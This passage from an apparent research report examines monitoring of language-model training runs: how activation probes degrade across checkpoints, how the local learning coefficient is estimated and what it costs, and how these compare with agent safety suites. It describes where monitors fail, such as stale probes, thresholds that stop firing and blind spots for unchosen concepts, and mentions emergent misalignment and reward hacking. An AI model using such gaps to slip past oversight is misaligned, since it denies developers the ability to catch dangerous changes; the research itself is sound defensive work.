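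Training changes the weights, so the same prompt produces different activations. In the two-number example, suppose further training moves every activation by (−2, −2). All the logistic scores fall by 4, from 3.5 to −0.5 for the harmful prompts and from −3.5 to −7.5 for the harmless ones. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUC is still 1, but with the threshold at 0 the probe now misses every harmful prompt. If training had moved the activations by (1, −1) instead, the scores would not have changed, because that movement is at right angles to w.

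Several groups have fitted probes on one version of a model and applied them, unchanged, to another:

- Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. The later versions were each developer's chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1.
- Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights.
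- Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, fine-tuned models on invented documents describing a behavior they should adopt. They then checked whether truth probes could still tell real things from fictional ones.
- Liu and colleagues trained their small transformers on an early pre-training checkpoint and tested them on the last.

| Change to the model | AUC of the unchanged probe | Source |
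|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning or distillation, four model families | Changed by −0.011 to +0.027 | Tsatsos |
| LoRA fine-tuning, two models | Median change −0.037; 43% of cases lost at least 0.05 | Duan |
| Invented documents, Qwen3-14B | 0.84 to 0.65 | Nutter and colleagues |
| Invented documents, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 to 0.82 | Nutter and colleagues |
| Pre-training, step 200,000 to the end | 0.76 to 0.75 | Liu and colleagues |

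Much of the difference between the first two results comes from the property each probe detects. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that use the same alarming words. Duan's probe for the same prompts was also stable, losing 0.05 or more in only 8% of cases across all the updates tested. Probes that detect personal information lost that much in 57% of cases. A developer therefore can't infer from one sound probe that the whole battery is sound.

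How far a direction has moved also doesn't reliably predict how well it still works. In Tsatsos's models, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts turned by 17° to 35°, with no clear relation to the change in AUC. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed persona vectors through 17 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The earliest usable vectors were roughly 73° from their final direction, and most of the movement happened early in training. Yet adding these early vectors to the activations of the finished chat model still pushed its answers toward the trait. This tested steering, however, and a vector that can steer a model might still detect the trait poorly.

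AUC can understate how much a trigger has degraded, because escalation depends on whether a score crosses a fixed threshold. Tsatsos's probes kept their AUC on the distilled models, but they flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 29–42%. Duan's high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but the share of positives they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

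Liu and colleagues added random noise to a checkpoint's weights to damage it. The checkpoint's average benchmark score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's predicted score fell only from 52% to 46%, so a trigger set at a ten-point drop in that prediction would not have fired.

A falling AUC can also mean that the probe is right and the model has changed. After the training on invented documents, Qwen3-14B assigned a 55% probability to Harry Potter being real, up from 1%. A truth probe that then separates real from fictional things less well may be correctly detecting this change.

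### Refitting or keeping fixed axes

The simplest fix for a stale probe is to refit it at each checkpoint. When Duan did this in a sample of 42 cases, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. If the labels describe the prompts, the developer can reuse them, and refitting takes one pass over the examples plus a short calculation. If the labels describe the model's own behavior, such as whether it lied, the developer needs new ones at each checkpoint and has to run the behavioral evaluation that the probe was supposed to avoid.

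Refitting also makes scores hard to compare. If a prompt scores 3 at one checkpoint and 4 at the next, either the model or the probe could account for the difference. Nghiem and colleagues avoid this by taking their seven directions once, from the starting model. If h_k is the average activation over their 115 prompts at checkpoint k, the drift along one direction is:

Δs = (h_k − h_0) · d

With d = (0.8, 0.6), a move from (2, 1) to (3, 3) gives Δs = 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2. The monitor for emergent misalignment (broad misaligned behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task) takes seven such numbers as input. The axes stay comparable throughout the run, but the honesty direction may no longer represent honesty by the end.

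Duan tried to keep an old probe usable without new labels by running the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 stale cases in the test, although a case counted as repaired if the probe regained half its lost AUC or got back above 0.70. The method suits a probe that classifies prompts, but not a monitor like Nghiem and colleagues', because the map would remove the drift that the monitor measures.

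Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred shared anchor examples. These angles would stay the same if training rotated all the activations together. A new checkpoint needs one unlabeled pass over the anchors, which takes far less compute than most agent evaluations. They mainly tested the method between unrelated models, which is harder than between neighboring checkpoints. On average, it preserved at least 85% of the AUC above chance. It also degraded less than ordinary probes when they fine-tuned a model. But it can fail badly. Probes trained on other models to predict correct math answers scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model's own activations scored about 0.78.

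On this evidence, a developer should keep the original directions for continuity and also test each probe on a small labeled set at every checkpoint. This adds a few hundred prompts per property and shows which probes still work and which need refitting.

### What a probe can miss

A probe detects only the property it was built for. McKenzie and colleagues point out that someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and that any concept left out becomes a blind spot. A battery of probes for honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking can't be expected to show that a checkpoint has become better at hacking.

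A probe may have learned something easier than the chosen property, such as cues in the prompt's wording. Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that used only the text of the prompt. On XSTest, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the text classifier. On a second set of prompts, the weakest probe scored 0.67 and the text classifier 0.64, so that probe added very little to what the wording alone could predict.

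A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. Steering is a partial check for this. If adding the probe's direction to the activations changes the model's answers, the direction can at least affect behavior. Nghiem and colleagues chose their layers this way. However, steering doesn't establish that the model relies on the direction when it isn't being steered.

*Represented but misread* (2026) found this kind of gap between checkpoints when it compared how base models and their post-trained versions judge the authorship of a text. Probes reading the tokens of the text itself gave similar results before and after post-training. Post-training changed how the model used that information at the later positions, where it forms its answer. A developer watching only the probes on the text would have seen almost no change.

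## Sampling-based complexity estimates and what they cost at one checkpoint

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how the loss responds when the weights change slightly. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for, so it could reveal a change that nobody anticipated. However, estimating it takes thousands of extra steps, each requiring about as much compute as a training step.

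### Volume and its exponent

We can picture the loss as a landscape. Each location is one setting of all the model's weights, and the height is the loss at that setting. A trained model lies near the bottom of a valley. In some valleys, almost any change to the weights raises the loss, while in others many weights can change with little effect.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by measuring how many nearby settings are almost as good as the trained one. Let V(m) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within a small margin m of the loss at the bottom. As m approaches zero, the volume shrinks, in the simplest case as a power of m:

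V(m) ≈ c × m^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. In other cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor, which changes much more slowly.

With one weight, w, the volume is a length. If the loss is w², it stays below m when w is between −√m and √m. That interval has length 2m^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2m^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4.

| Margin m | Length if the loss is w² | Length if the loss is w⁴ |
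|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.632 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the margin becomes 100 times smaller, the interval for w² shrinks by a factor of 10 and the interval for w⁴ by a factor of about 3.2. The w⁴ model is simpler in the sense that its weight needs less precision. Steepening the w² valley to 100w² makes its interval a tenth as long at every margin, but the exponent is still 1/2.

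When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC is the sum of their contributions. A quadratic term contributes 1/2, a quartic term 1/4, and an unused weight 0. Weights can also compensate for one another. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the two weights together have an LLC of 1/2. Neural networks have a lot of this redundancy. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of around 1,000 for an image classifier with 1.9 million weights.

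The LLC measures complexity only in a narrow sense. Lau and colleagues describe an artificial model whose one weight blends a very simple function with a random lookup table, and the lookup table has a lower LLC (1/16) than the simple function (1/2). A falling LLC therefore doesn't show that a model's behavior has become simpler, let alone safer.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The estimator instead moves the weights around at random near the checkpoint and measures how much the loss rises on average:

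estimated LLC = n × β × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data examples, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. The sampled weights follow a probability distribution proportional to

exp(−nβ × L(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w*|²)

where L is the loss and w* is the checkpoint. The first term favors weights with low loss. The second favors weights close to the checkpoint, with strength γ.

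The one-weight example shows why this recovers the exponent. Without the second term, a loss of w² gives a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss equals that variance, and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴ the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples by taking a random walk that starts at the checkpoint. Each step changes the weights by

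Δw = −(s/2) × nβ × g + (s/2) × γ × (w* − w) + noise

where s is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, and the noise has variance s. The first term moves the weights downhill, and the second pulls them back toward the checkpoint. The noise keeps them from settling at the bottom.

Suppose the loss is w², the checkpoint is at 0, and the walk has reached w = 0.1. With nβ = 30, γ = 1 and s = 0.001, the next step moves the weight by −0.003 from the downhill term, −0.00005 from the pull, and typically around 0.03 in either direction from the noise. Noise dominates a single step, but the downhill term accumulates over many steps and keeps the weight at a typical distance of about 0.13 from the checkpoint.

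Each such walk is called a chain, and researchers usually average over several. Each step takes roughly as much compute as a training step because it requires a gradient. Computing the gradient already requires the batch's loss, so the sampler can reuse that loss in the average.

### Stages in the training of a small language model

In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that the estimated LLC of small autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, changed suddenly when the networks switched to a different way of encoding data. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the LLC to follow the training of a two-layer language model with about 3.4 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps on roughly 5 billion tokens. They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and used its plateaus, where it briefly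 stopped rising or falling, to divide training into five stages. They then checked whether the model's behavior and internal structure had changed in each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use information about position |
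| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, began to focus on the previous token; the LLC fell |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Other heads learned to find earlier occurrences of the current token, and the model began to learn from context |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

After the fourth stage, for example, the model was better at predicting the fragments of the name "Dursley" when the name had appeared earlier in the text. The researchers compared five training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The first four stages appeared in all five runs, and the fifth stage split further in three of them.

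A second, much smaller model is more relevant to safety. It had about 52,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its predictions on typical inputs kept improving, but it became worse at handling unusually large inputs. A developer watching only the ordinary loss would have missed the decline. The LLC fell sharply over the same period, but many of the model's normalization weights were also collapsing to zero. The researchers suspect this collapse explains part of the fall, so the LLC may have responded to it and not to the loss of robustness. In this model, standard curvature measures missed three of the four stage boundaries identified using the LLC.

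Hoogland and colleagues found these stages after training had finished, and didn't test whether the LLC could have triggered an alarm during the run. A plateau becomes recognizable only once the curve has continued past it, and its exact boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how close to zero a slope must be to count as flat. The researchers also expect only large-scale changes to be visible as separate stages.

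There is some theory behind the stages. In Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible weight settings by how well they explain the data, the preferred region is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × L + λ × ln(n)

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. The first is preferred until n reaches about 19,800 examples. Beyond that, the second is preferred because its 0.01 advantage in loss outweighs its extra complexity. At the switch, loss would fall and complexity would rise at the same time, and fairly abruptly.

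Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for this tradeoff in models trained on a fixed set of regression problems. When the set had 16 to 128 problems, the models first approached a general method and then shifted toward one specialized to the problems in the set. Their performance on new problems improved and then got worse. The finished models' LLCs were consistent with the theory: the specialized solution grew more complex as the set grew, and became more complex than the general one at about the set size where this shift first appeared. However, the formula applies to Bayesian inference, and extending it to ordinary training is still an analogy. The tradeoff also doesn't explain stages in which the LLC falls.

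### Choosing the settings

The estimate depends on several settings that the developer has to choose.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size s | The chain doesn't spread out in time, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or infinite |
| Pull γ | The chain can escape to a region of lower loss, and the estimate can be negative | The samples reflect the pull more than the loss |
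| nβ | The loss has too little influence on the samples | The sampler needs smaller steps and longer chains |
| Steps per chain | The estimate is too low | The extra steps waste compute |
| Number of chains | The estimate is noisy | The extra chains waste compute |

In the one-weight example, the pull can halve the estimate. With a loss of w², perfect sampling gives an estimate of nβ/(2nβ + γ). If nβ is 30 and γ is 1, this is 0.49, close to the true value of 0.5. If γ is raised to 60, the estimate falls to 0.25, which is what a loss of w⁴ would give without any pull.

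Carroll and colleagues chose their settings by estimating the LLC at a few checkpoints for many combinations of step size and nβ, then plotting the estimate against step size. The estimate was still changing at very small step sizes, because the chains had not spread out, and the chains diverged at very large ones. They looked for a plateau between these extremes, where changing the step size made little difference to the estimate. Within that range, they preferred a high nβ, to stay close to the theory, and then a large step size, to keep the chains short.

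Lau and colleagues add a check from an older sampling method, which accepts or rejects each step according to its numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but the software can still calculate the probability that the older method would have accepted it. Lau and colleagues recommend an average probability of 0.90 to 0.95. A lower average indicates that the steps are too large.

Even careful tuning gave mixed results. Carroll and colleagues compared the average loss early and late in the retained part of each chain. The two averages differed by less than 1% of the overall average at 16 of 25 checkpoints and by less than 2% at 22. Most chains appeared far from converged under a stricter statistical test, but the researchers disregarded it as too sensitive to tiny trends. They describe their settings as a compromise, because they wanted to use the same ones for every model.

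This compromise is harder to make during a live run. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings which worked well at the end of training could make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints. A developer who starts monitoring early instead has to choose settings that will work on checkpoints that don't exist yet. Changing the settings partway through could produce a jump in the estimates even if the model had hardly changed. Hoogland and colleagues avoid another source of false jumps by using the same noise and batches at every checkpoint.

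### Reported costs

Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with 100 text sequences per step. Each checkpoint therefore took 4,000 steps, equal to 8% of the steps in the entire training run, and about 410 million tokens. By comparison, a reading from Nghiem and colleagues' seven probes takes around 11,500 tokens.

| Model | LLC estimates | Training | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
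| Two-layer language model, first run | About 200 A100 GPU-hours over all checkpoints | About 6 A100 GPU-hours | Hoogland and colleagues |
| Same model, additional runs with fewer chains | About 2 TPU-hours per run | About 1.5 TPU-hours | Hoogland and colleagues |
| Regression model, 52,000 weights | Up to 72 CPU-hours per run | 1 to 5 TPU-hours | Hoogland and colleagues |
| Regression model, 2.65 million weights | About 1 TPU-hour per run | 3 to 4 TPU-hours | Carroll and colleagues |

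For the first run, estimating the LLC took 200 hours of computing time, about 33 times as much as training the model. Most of the study's analysis used 500 checkpoints, spaced 100 steps apart. If the 200 hours covered those same checkpoints, each estimate took about 24 minutes. Using fewer chains reduced the computing time for estimation to slightly more than training took.

Carroll and colleagues' figure looks much better, but it probably covers only about one checkpoint per run. They used 8 chains of 4,000 steps, with the same batch size as in training, for a total of 32,000 steps, or 21% of the training run's 150,000. At the speed of training, this would take 0.6 to 0.9 TPU-hours. Their main results used only the finished models, so they didn't need an estimate at every checkpoint.

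These ratios are so high partly because the training runs were short. If the number of sampling steps stayed the same, each estimate would be a tiny fraction of the total for a run on trillions of tokens. Any projection to an 8-billion-parameter model depends on that large assumption. When Lau and colleagues moved from test networks with about 1,000 weights to ones with about 100 million, they had to make the steps 25 times smaller and the chains five times longer.

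Sampling is also harder to set up than a probe reading. SGLD needs gradients for every weight it moves, so sampling a whole large model requires hardware similar to that used for training. The published costs appear to leave out staff time for sweeping the settings and inspecting chains, and none of these studies reports those hours.

### Checks against known answers

Deep linear networks are the most realistic models whose true learning coefficient is known. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, without the nonlinear steps that give ordinary networks most of their power. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the weights can change in many directions without changing the loss. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024.

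Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million weights and compared their estimates with this formula. The estimates closely followed the true values across the whole range, including when they used weights found by ordinary training. However, they had tuned the sampler separately for each size, and some chains still diverged. The formula also gives the lowest LLC among the best solutions, which might differ slightly from the LLC of the solution they sampled.

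SGLD also has a theoretical weakness. It computes gradients on small batches to save time, while sampling methods with formal guarantees use the whole dataset. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, point out that using small batches removes the guarantee of unbiased samples. They compared the two approaches on a small nonlinear network, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimates were nearly identical, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets. This is reassuring about the small batches, but it doesn't establish that either method gives the true LLC. Furman and Lau say that determining whether they do for nonlinear networks would require substantial new mathematics.

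They also tracked the LLC while a deep linear network trained. It rose each time the network learned a more complex mapping, as the theory predicts. But the training loss showed the same changes, so a developer would have gained nothing from also estimating the LLC, which takes more compute.

The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, but a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull toward the checkpoint, though they consider why this works an open problem.

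Without known values, researchers can only compare estimates made under the same conditions. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and greater momentum led to lower LLCs and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. A planned change in the learning rate might therefore cause a false alarm by shifting the LLC without any change that matters for safety. The researchers also removed negative and divergent estimates by hand. An automated monitor would need a rule for these cases, such as rerunning the chain or escalating anyway.

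Better samplers may help. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark on deep linear networks, found that samplers that adapt the step size to each weight estimated the LLC more accurately. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a sampler of this kind on transformers, the networks behind current language models.

### Larger models and parts of models

Researchers have since moved well beyond models with a few million weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that others have applied LLC estimation and related methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. So the estimator can run on models of that size, but it is less clear what its estimates mean.

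Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, whose 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 larger blocks called MLPs. They measured the LLC of each component at all 154 published checkpoints, changing that component's weights while holding the rest fixed. With ordinary settings, SGLD moved individual weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the model at that checkpoint. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions made the estimates reflect only the pull. Setting γ to 60 caused the same problem in the one-weight example.

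They therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stayed almost the same. They also replaced the usual loss with the difference between the altered model's predictions and the checkpoint's. This makes the checkpoint an exact minimum, which removes the difficulty with half-trained models.

The study also tested whether these measurements correspond to the model's behavior. The researchers first identified which components help Pythia-1B match brackets by removing components' outputs and observing the effect on its predictions. Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect, but most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more informative about individual components, but it didn't track the growth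 of components that were already part of the bracket-matching mechanism. For monitoring, this is moderate evidence that such measurements change when a skill develops, though the skill was harmless and the researchers had chosen it in advance.

A related measurement, the susceptibility, estimates how a component's sampled loss would respond to a slight shift in the training data, for example toward more computer code. *Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to separate known groups of attention heads in a model with 3 million parameters. The paper describes sampling quality as the main limitation.

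Most of this work concerns pre-training, but some of the behaviors that worry developers most, such as reward hacking, arise during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains the model to maximize a reward, and there may be no ordinary prediction loss to sample. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the reward the model earns and the best it could have earned.

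### Whether the LLC tracks anything dangerous

No published study appears to tie a change in the LLC to a dangerous capability or propensity. Researchers have matched changes in the LLC to behavioral changes such as learning common word sequences, learning from context and becoming less robust to unusual inputs. A monitor that escalated at every plateau in Hoogland and colleagues' language model would have triggered four full evaluations, all for harmless changes.

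The closest work on misalignment plots the loss landscape instead of estimating an LLC. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) examines emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. It compares moving the weights in the direction of that fine-tuning with moving them in the direction of fine-tuning on secure code. General knowledge held up similarly well in both directions, but safety deteriorated in the insecure direction.

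If this pattern is typical, an LLC estimated on general text could miss the change, because the model would predict that text almost as well as before. A developer could estimate the LLC on safety-related data instead, since it depends on the data used to compute the loss. But the developer would then have to decide in advance which behavior to watch, losing the LLC's main advantage over a probe while using far more compute per checkpoint.

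## The three costs compared on one training run

The first premise of the case for tiering is that the signal takes much less compute than the evaluation. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (weights), provides a test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training it on 1.2 trillion tokens with 320 A100 GPUs, which took about 21 days, or 161,000 GPU-hours. Every 50 billion tokens, the team saved a checkpoint and ran five multiple-choice benchmarks and four measures of the model's interpretability. This produced 24 checkpoints, one about every 21 hours, or 6,700 GPU-hours.

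The team did not run trait probes, LLC estimates or an agent suite, so the costs below are estimates. They are calculated as if Steerling were an ordinary model that generates one token at a time, although it fills in masked tokens in blocks.

### From tokens to GPU-hours

Running text through a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Computing gradients as well brings this to 6. Training therefore took roughly

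6 × 8 billion × 1.2 trillion = 5.8 × 10^22 operations

Dividing by 161,000 GPU-hours gives 3.6 × 10^17 operations per GPU-hour, or 99 trillion per second. This is about a third of the A100's peak, which *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) lists as 312 trillion. At this rate, one GPU can process 7.4 million tokens an hour when computing gradients and 22 million when not.

Madsen and colleagues' count, which includes a later 150-billion-token training stage, is 17% higher than this rule gives. The difference is too small to affect the comparisons below.

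### Probes

For the seven probes of Nghiem and colleagues, at an assumed 11,500 tokens per reading, the model performs

2 × 8 billion × 11,500 = 1.8 × 10^14 operations

One GPU would finish the measurement in about 2 seconds per checkpoint, or 45 seconds for all 24. Loading the weights would probably take longer. Checking the probes on 300 labeled prompts each would add 210,000 tokens, or 34 seconds per checkpoint.

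### LLC estimates

With the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model (20 chains of 200 steps), an estimate processes about 410 million tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 410 million = 2.0 × 10^19 operations

That is 55 GPU-hours per checkpoint, or about 1,320 GPU-hours over 24 checkpoints, which is 0.8% of the training run. In the small experiments of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by contrast, one estimate took 5 GPU-hours and an entire training run took 3.

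The 55 hours may not be enough for a reliable estimate. Hoogland and colleagues chose these settings for a model more than 2,000 times smaller than Steerling, and Ji and colleagues found that ordinary sampler settings moved the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model too far.

For Pythia-6.9B, a model closer to Steerling's size, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses 4 chains of 100 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. That is 26 million tokens, which would take 3.5 GPU-hours at Steerling's training rate. The Pythia estimate took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a newer and faster chip, so sampling seems to have run less efficiently than Steerling's training. Both figures for Steerling may therefore be too low.

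It is unclear how good the estimate that uses less compute is. The researchers had to reduce the step size from 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.000003 for the largest, and they describe the resulting LLCs, which were in the hundreds, as unrealistic for large networks. Within each model, however, the estimates rose steadily for much of training with the precision needed to store the weights without damaging the model much. This is some evidence that the estimates can be used to compare checkpoints of a single run, even if their absolute values are wrong.

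A different complexity measure might avoid most of the computation. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) compares the LLC, which takes 4,400 passes with gradients per estimate, with a measure that needs one forward pass and a matrix calculation for each layer. In two experimental setups, the one-pass measure clearly separated checkpoints before and after a transition. The LLC did so clearly in one setup and only marginally in the other.

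### Behavioral suites

Steerling's five benchmarks have about 28,000 questions in total. The questions are multiple-choice, so the model doesn't need to generate any text. If scoring each question takes 1,000 tokens, one sweep takes 1.3 GPU-hours.

An agent suite takes more compute because the model has to generate text. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents, ran about 1,000 attempts per model, averaging 20 turns each. This took roughly 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens per model. Steerling's checkpoints would need instruction training before they could attempt such tasks, but we can use the same token counts to estimate the compute for any model of this size.

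Reading 100 million tokens would take 4.5 GPU-hours at the training rate. Writing is slower per token because the GPU has to fetch all the weights from memory for every new token, which leaves its arithmetic units mostly idle. At the memory speed given in *Human-Less LLM Serving*, an 8-billion-parameter model serving one conversation at a time could write at most about 127 tokens per second. Serving many conversations together, called batching, shares each fetch among them. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) found that batching raised one audio model's use of an H100 from 0.1% of peak to 10%.

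Assuming 10% of peak on an A100 as well, the model generates 1,950 tokens per second, so 50 million tokens take 7 GPU-hours and the whole suite takes about 12. Real evaluations can be much slower. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) reports 92,900 tokens and 358 seconds per prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or 260 tokens per second. If that was on one GPU, Risky-Bench's 50 million tokens would take 54 GPU-hours at the same speed, and the whole suite would take 58.

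An LLC estimate, at 3.5 to 55 GPU-hours, can therefore take as much compute as an automated agent suite, at 12 to 58. This matters because tiering saves compute only when

signal cost < (1 − share of checkpoints flagged) × evaluation cost

With a 12-hour suite, a 55-hour LLC estimate uses more compute than it saves, even if it never flags a checkpoint. A 3.5-hour estimate saves compute if it flags fewer than about 70% of checkpoints. A probe saves compute at almost any flagging rate.

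The LLC looks better as a trigger for longer evaluations. Giving a model 50 million tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks would take 175 GPU-hours if the GPU processed every token at the full reading rate, and about 560 if the model wrote them all. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), which estimated models' chances of solving math problems from different points in their reasoning, used 4,047 A100-hours for seven models, or nearly 580 each on average. If the LLC turned out to predict anything dangerous, a developer could put it in a middle tier, between probes or short benchmarks and longer evaluations like these.

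### Setup, checkpoint and alarm costs

The total cost of a signal includes more than the compute used at each checkpoint. Setup is a one-time cost, although the developer may have to repeat it for a new model or training method. The marginal cost recurs at every checkpoint. The alarm cost arises only when the signal crosses its threshold, and includes checking whether the signal malfunctioned.

The table assumes one eight-GPU machine, a fortieth of the hardware used to train Steerling. All the staff times are rough assumptions.

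| Measurement | One-off setup | Compute per checkpoint | Elapsed time | Staff time per checkpoint | Staff time per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven probes | 2–4 weeks of staff time, a few GPU-hours | 2 GPU-seconds, or 36 with checks | About a minute | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Short benchmarks | 1 day of staff time | 1.3 GPU-hours | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| LLC | 1–3 weeks of staff time, 500–9,900 GPU-hours | 3.5–55 GPU-hours | 30 minutes to 7 hours | 15 minutes | 1–2 days |
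| Agent suite | 1–2 weeks of staff time | 12–58 GPU-hours | 2–7 hours | 2 hours | 2–5 days |

The elapsed time for the agent suite assumes about 100 virtual machines working in parallel. In *ReproBench* (2026), where agents try to reproduce software vulnerabilities, 369 attempts took a total of 88.9 hours, or about 14 minutes each. Running 1,000 attempts of that length one after another would take ten days. They would also use more tokens than the suite in the table, averaging 3.2 million per attempt, mostly conversation history that the model reprocesses at every turn. Unless software stores the processed history, 1,000 attempts would take over 140 GPU-hours.

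The setup figure for probes is for a monitor of fine-tuning runs. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated each model's monitor on 156 checkpoints from 12 short fine-tuning runs. If each checkpoint answers 72 questions, as their final checkpoints did, a judge model must grade about 11,200 answers. Training the small models and generating the answers takes only a few GPU-hours.

Calibrating a pre-training monitor on 12 more runs like Steerling's would take 1.9 million GPU-hours, so a developer would have to calibrate on smaller models and hope that the result transfers. Madsen and colleagues did something similar when they used small models to predict the finished Steerling's scores on their interpretability measures. Three of the four predictions were close. The fourth was for a measure of overlap between two parts of the model, where they predicted 2.16 from total compute and found 1.55.

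Choosing settings for the LLC estimates could take more compute than using them to monitor the run. A developer who tries every combination of five step sizes, four strengths of pull toward the checkpoint and three values of nβ at three checkpoints would need 180 estimates. At the larger settings, these would take 9,900 GPU-hours, over seven times as many as monitoring the whole run. Using one chain instead of 20 for these trials would reduce the total to about 500 GPU-hours. Someone also has to check the chains for failures, which Hoogland and colleagues do by plotting each estimate as it develops.

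Staff time usually costs more than compute. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour and $150 per hour of skilled staff time, one staff hour costs as much as 75 GPU-hours. The larger LLC estimate costs $110 in compute and about $40 in staff time. The agent suite costs $24 to $116 in compute and $300 in staff time, which is enough for one person to read 20 of the 1,000 transcripts at six minutes each. On these assumptions, the LLC estimate is cheaper than the suite overall, but only by a factor of two or three. A probe reading costs about $12, nearly all of it for the time someone takes to glance at the result.

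An alarm can waste much more compute if it leads to a human assessment lasting up to two weeks. In two weeks, Steerling's run would have passed 16 more checkpoints, or two-thirds of its length. Pausing the run would leave 320 GPUs idle for a total of 107,500 GPU-hours, unless the developer had other work for them. Continuing the run could waste the same amount of compute if the alarm proved correct and the developer had to return to an earlier checkpoint. In both cases, that is about 80 times the compute needed to estimate the LLC at every checkpoint.

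### Which costs grow with the model

For a fixed number of tokens, the compute for all three measurements grows in proportion to parameter count. On a model 50 times larger than Steerling, a probe reading would take about 90 GPU-seconds, an LLC estimate at the larger settings 2,750 GPU-hours, and the agent suite at least 580 GPU-hours.

Training compute grows with model size at the same rate, however, so model size cancels out. An LLC estimate's share of training compute is its 410 million tokens divided by the number of training tokens. That share would shrink on a longer run, but it would rise if larger models needed longer chains. With chains ten times as long, 24 estimates would use 8% of Steerling's training compute.

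The agent suite can grow for a different reason, as more capable models can use longer attempts. The number of probe prompts doesn't need to change. Staff time doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, though longer attempts produce longer transcripts to read.

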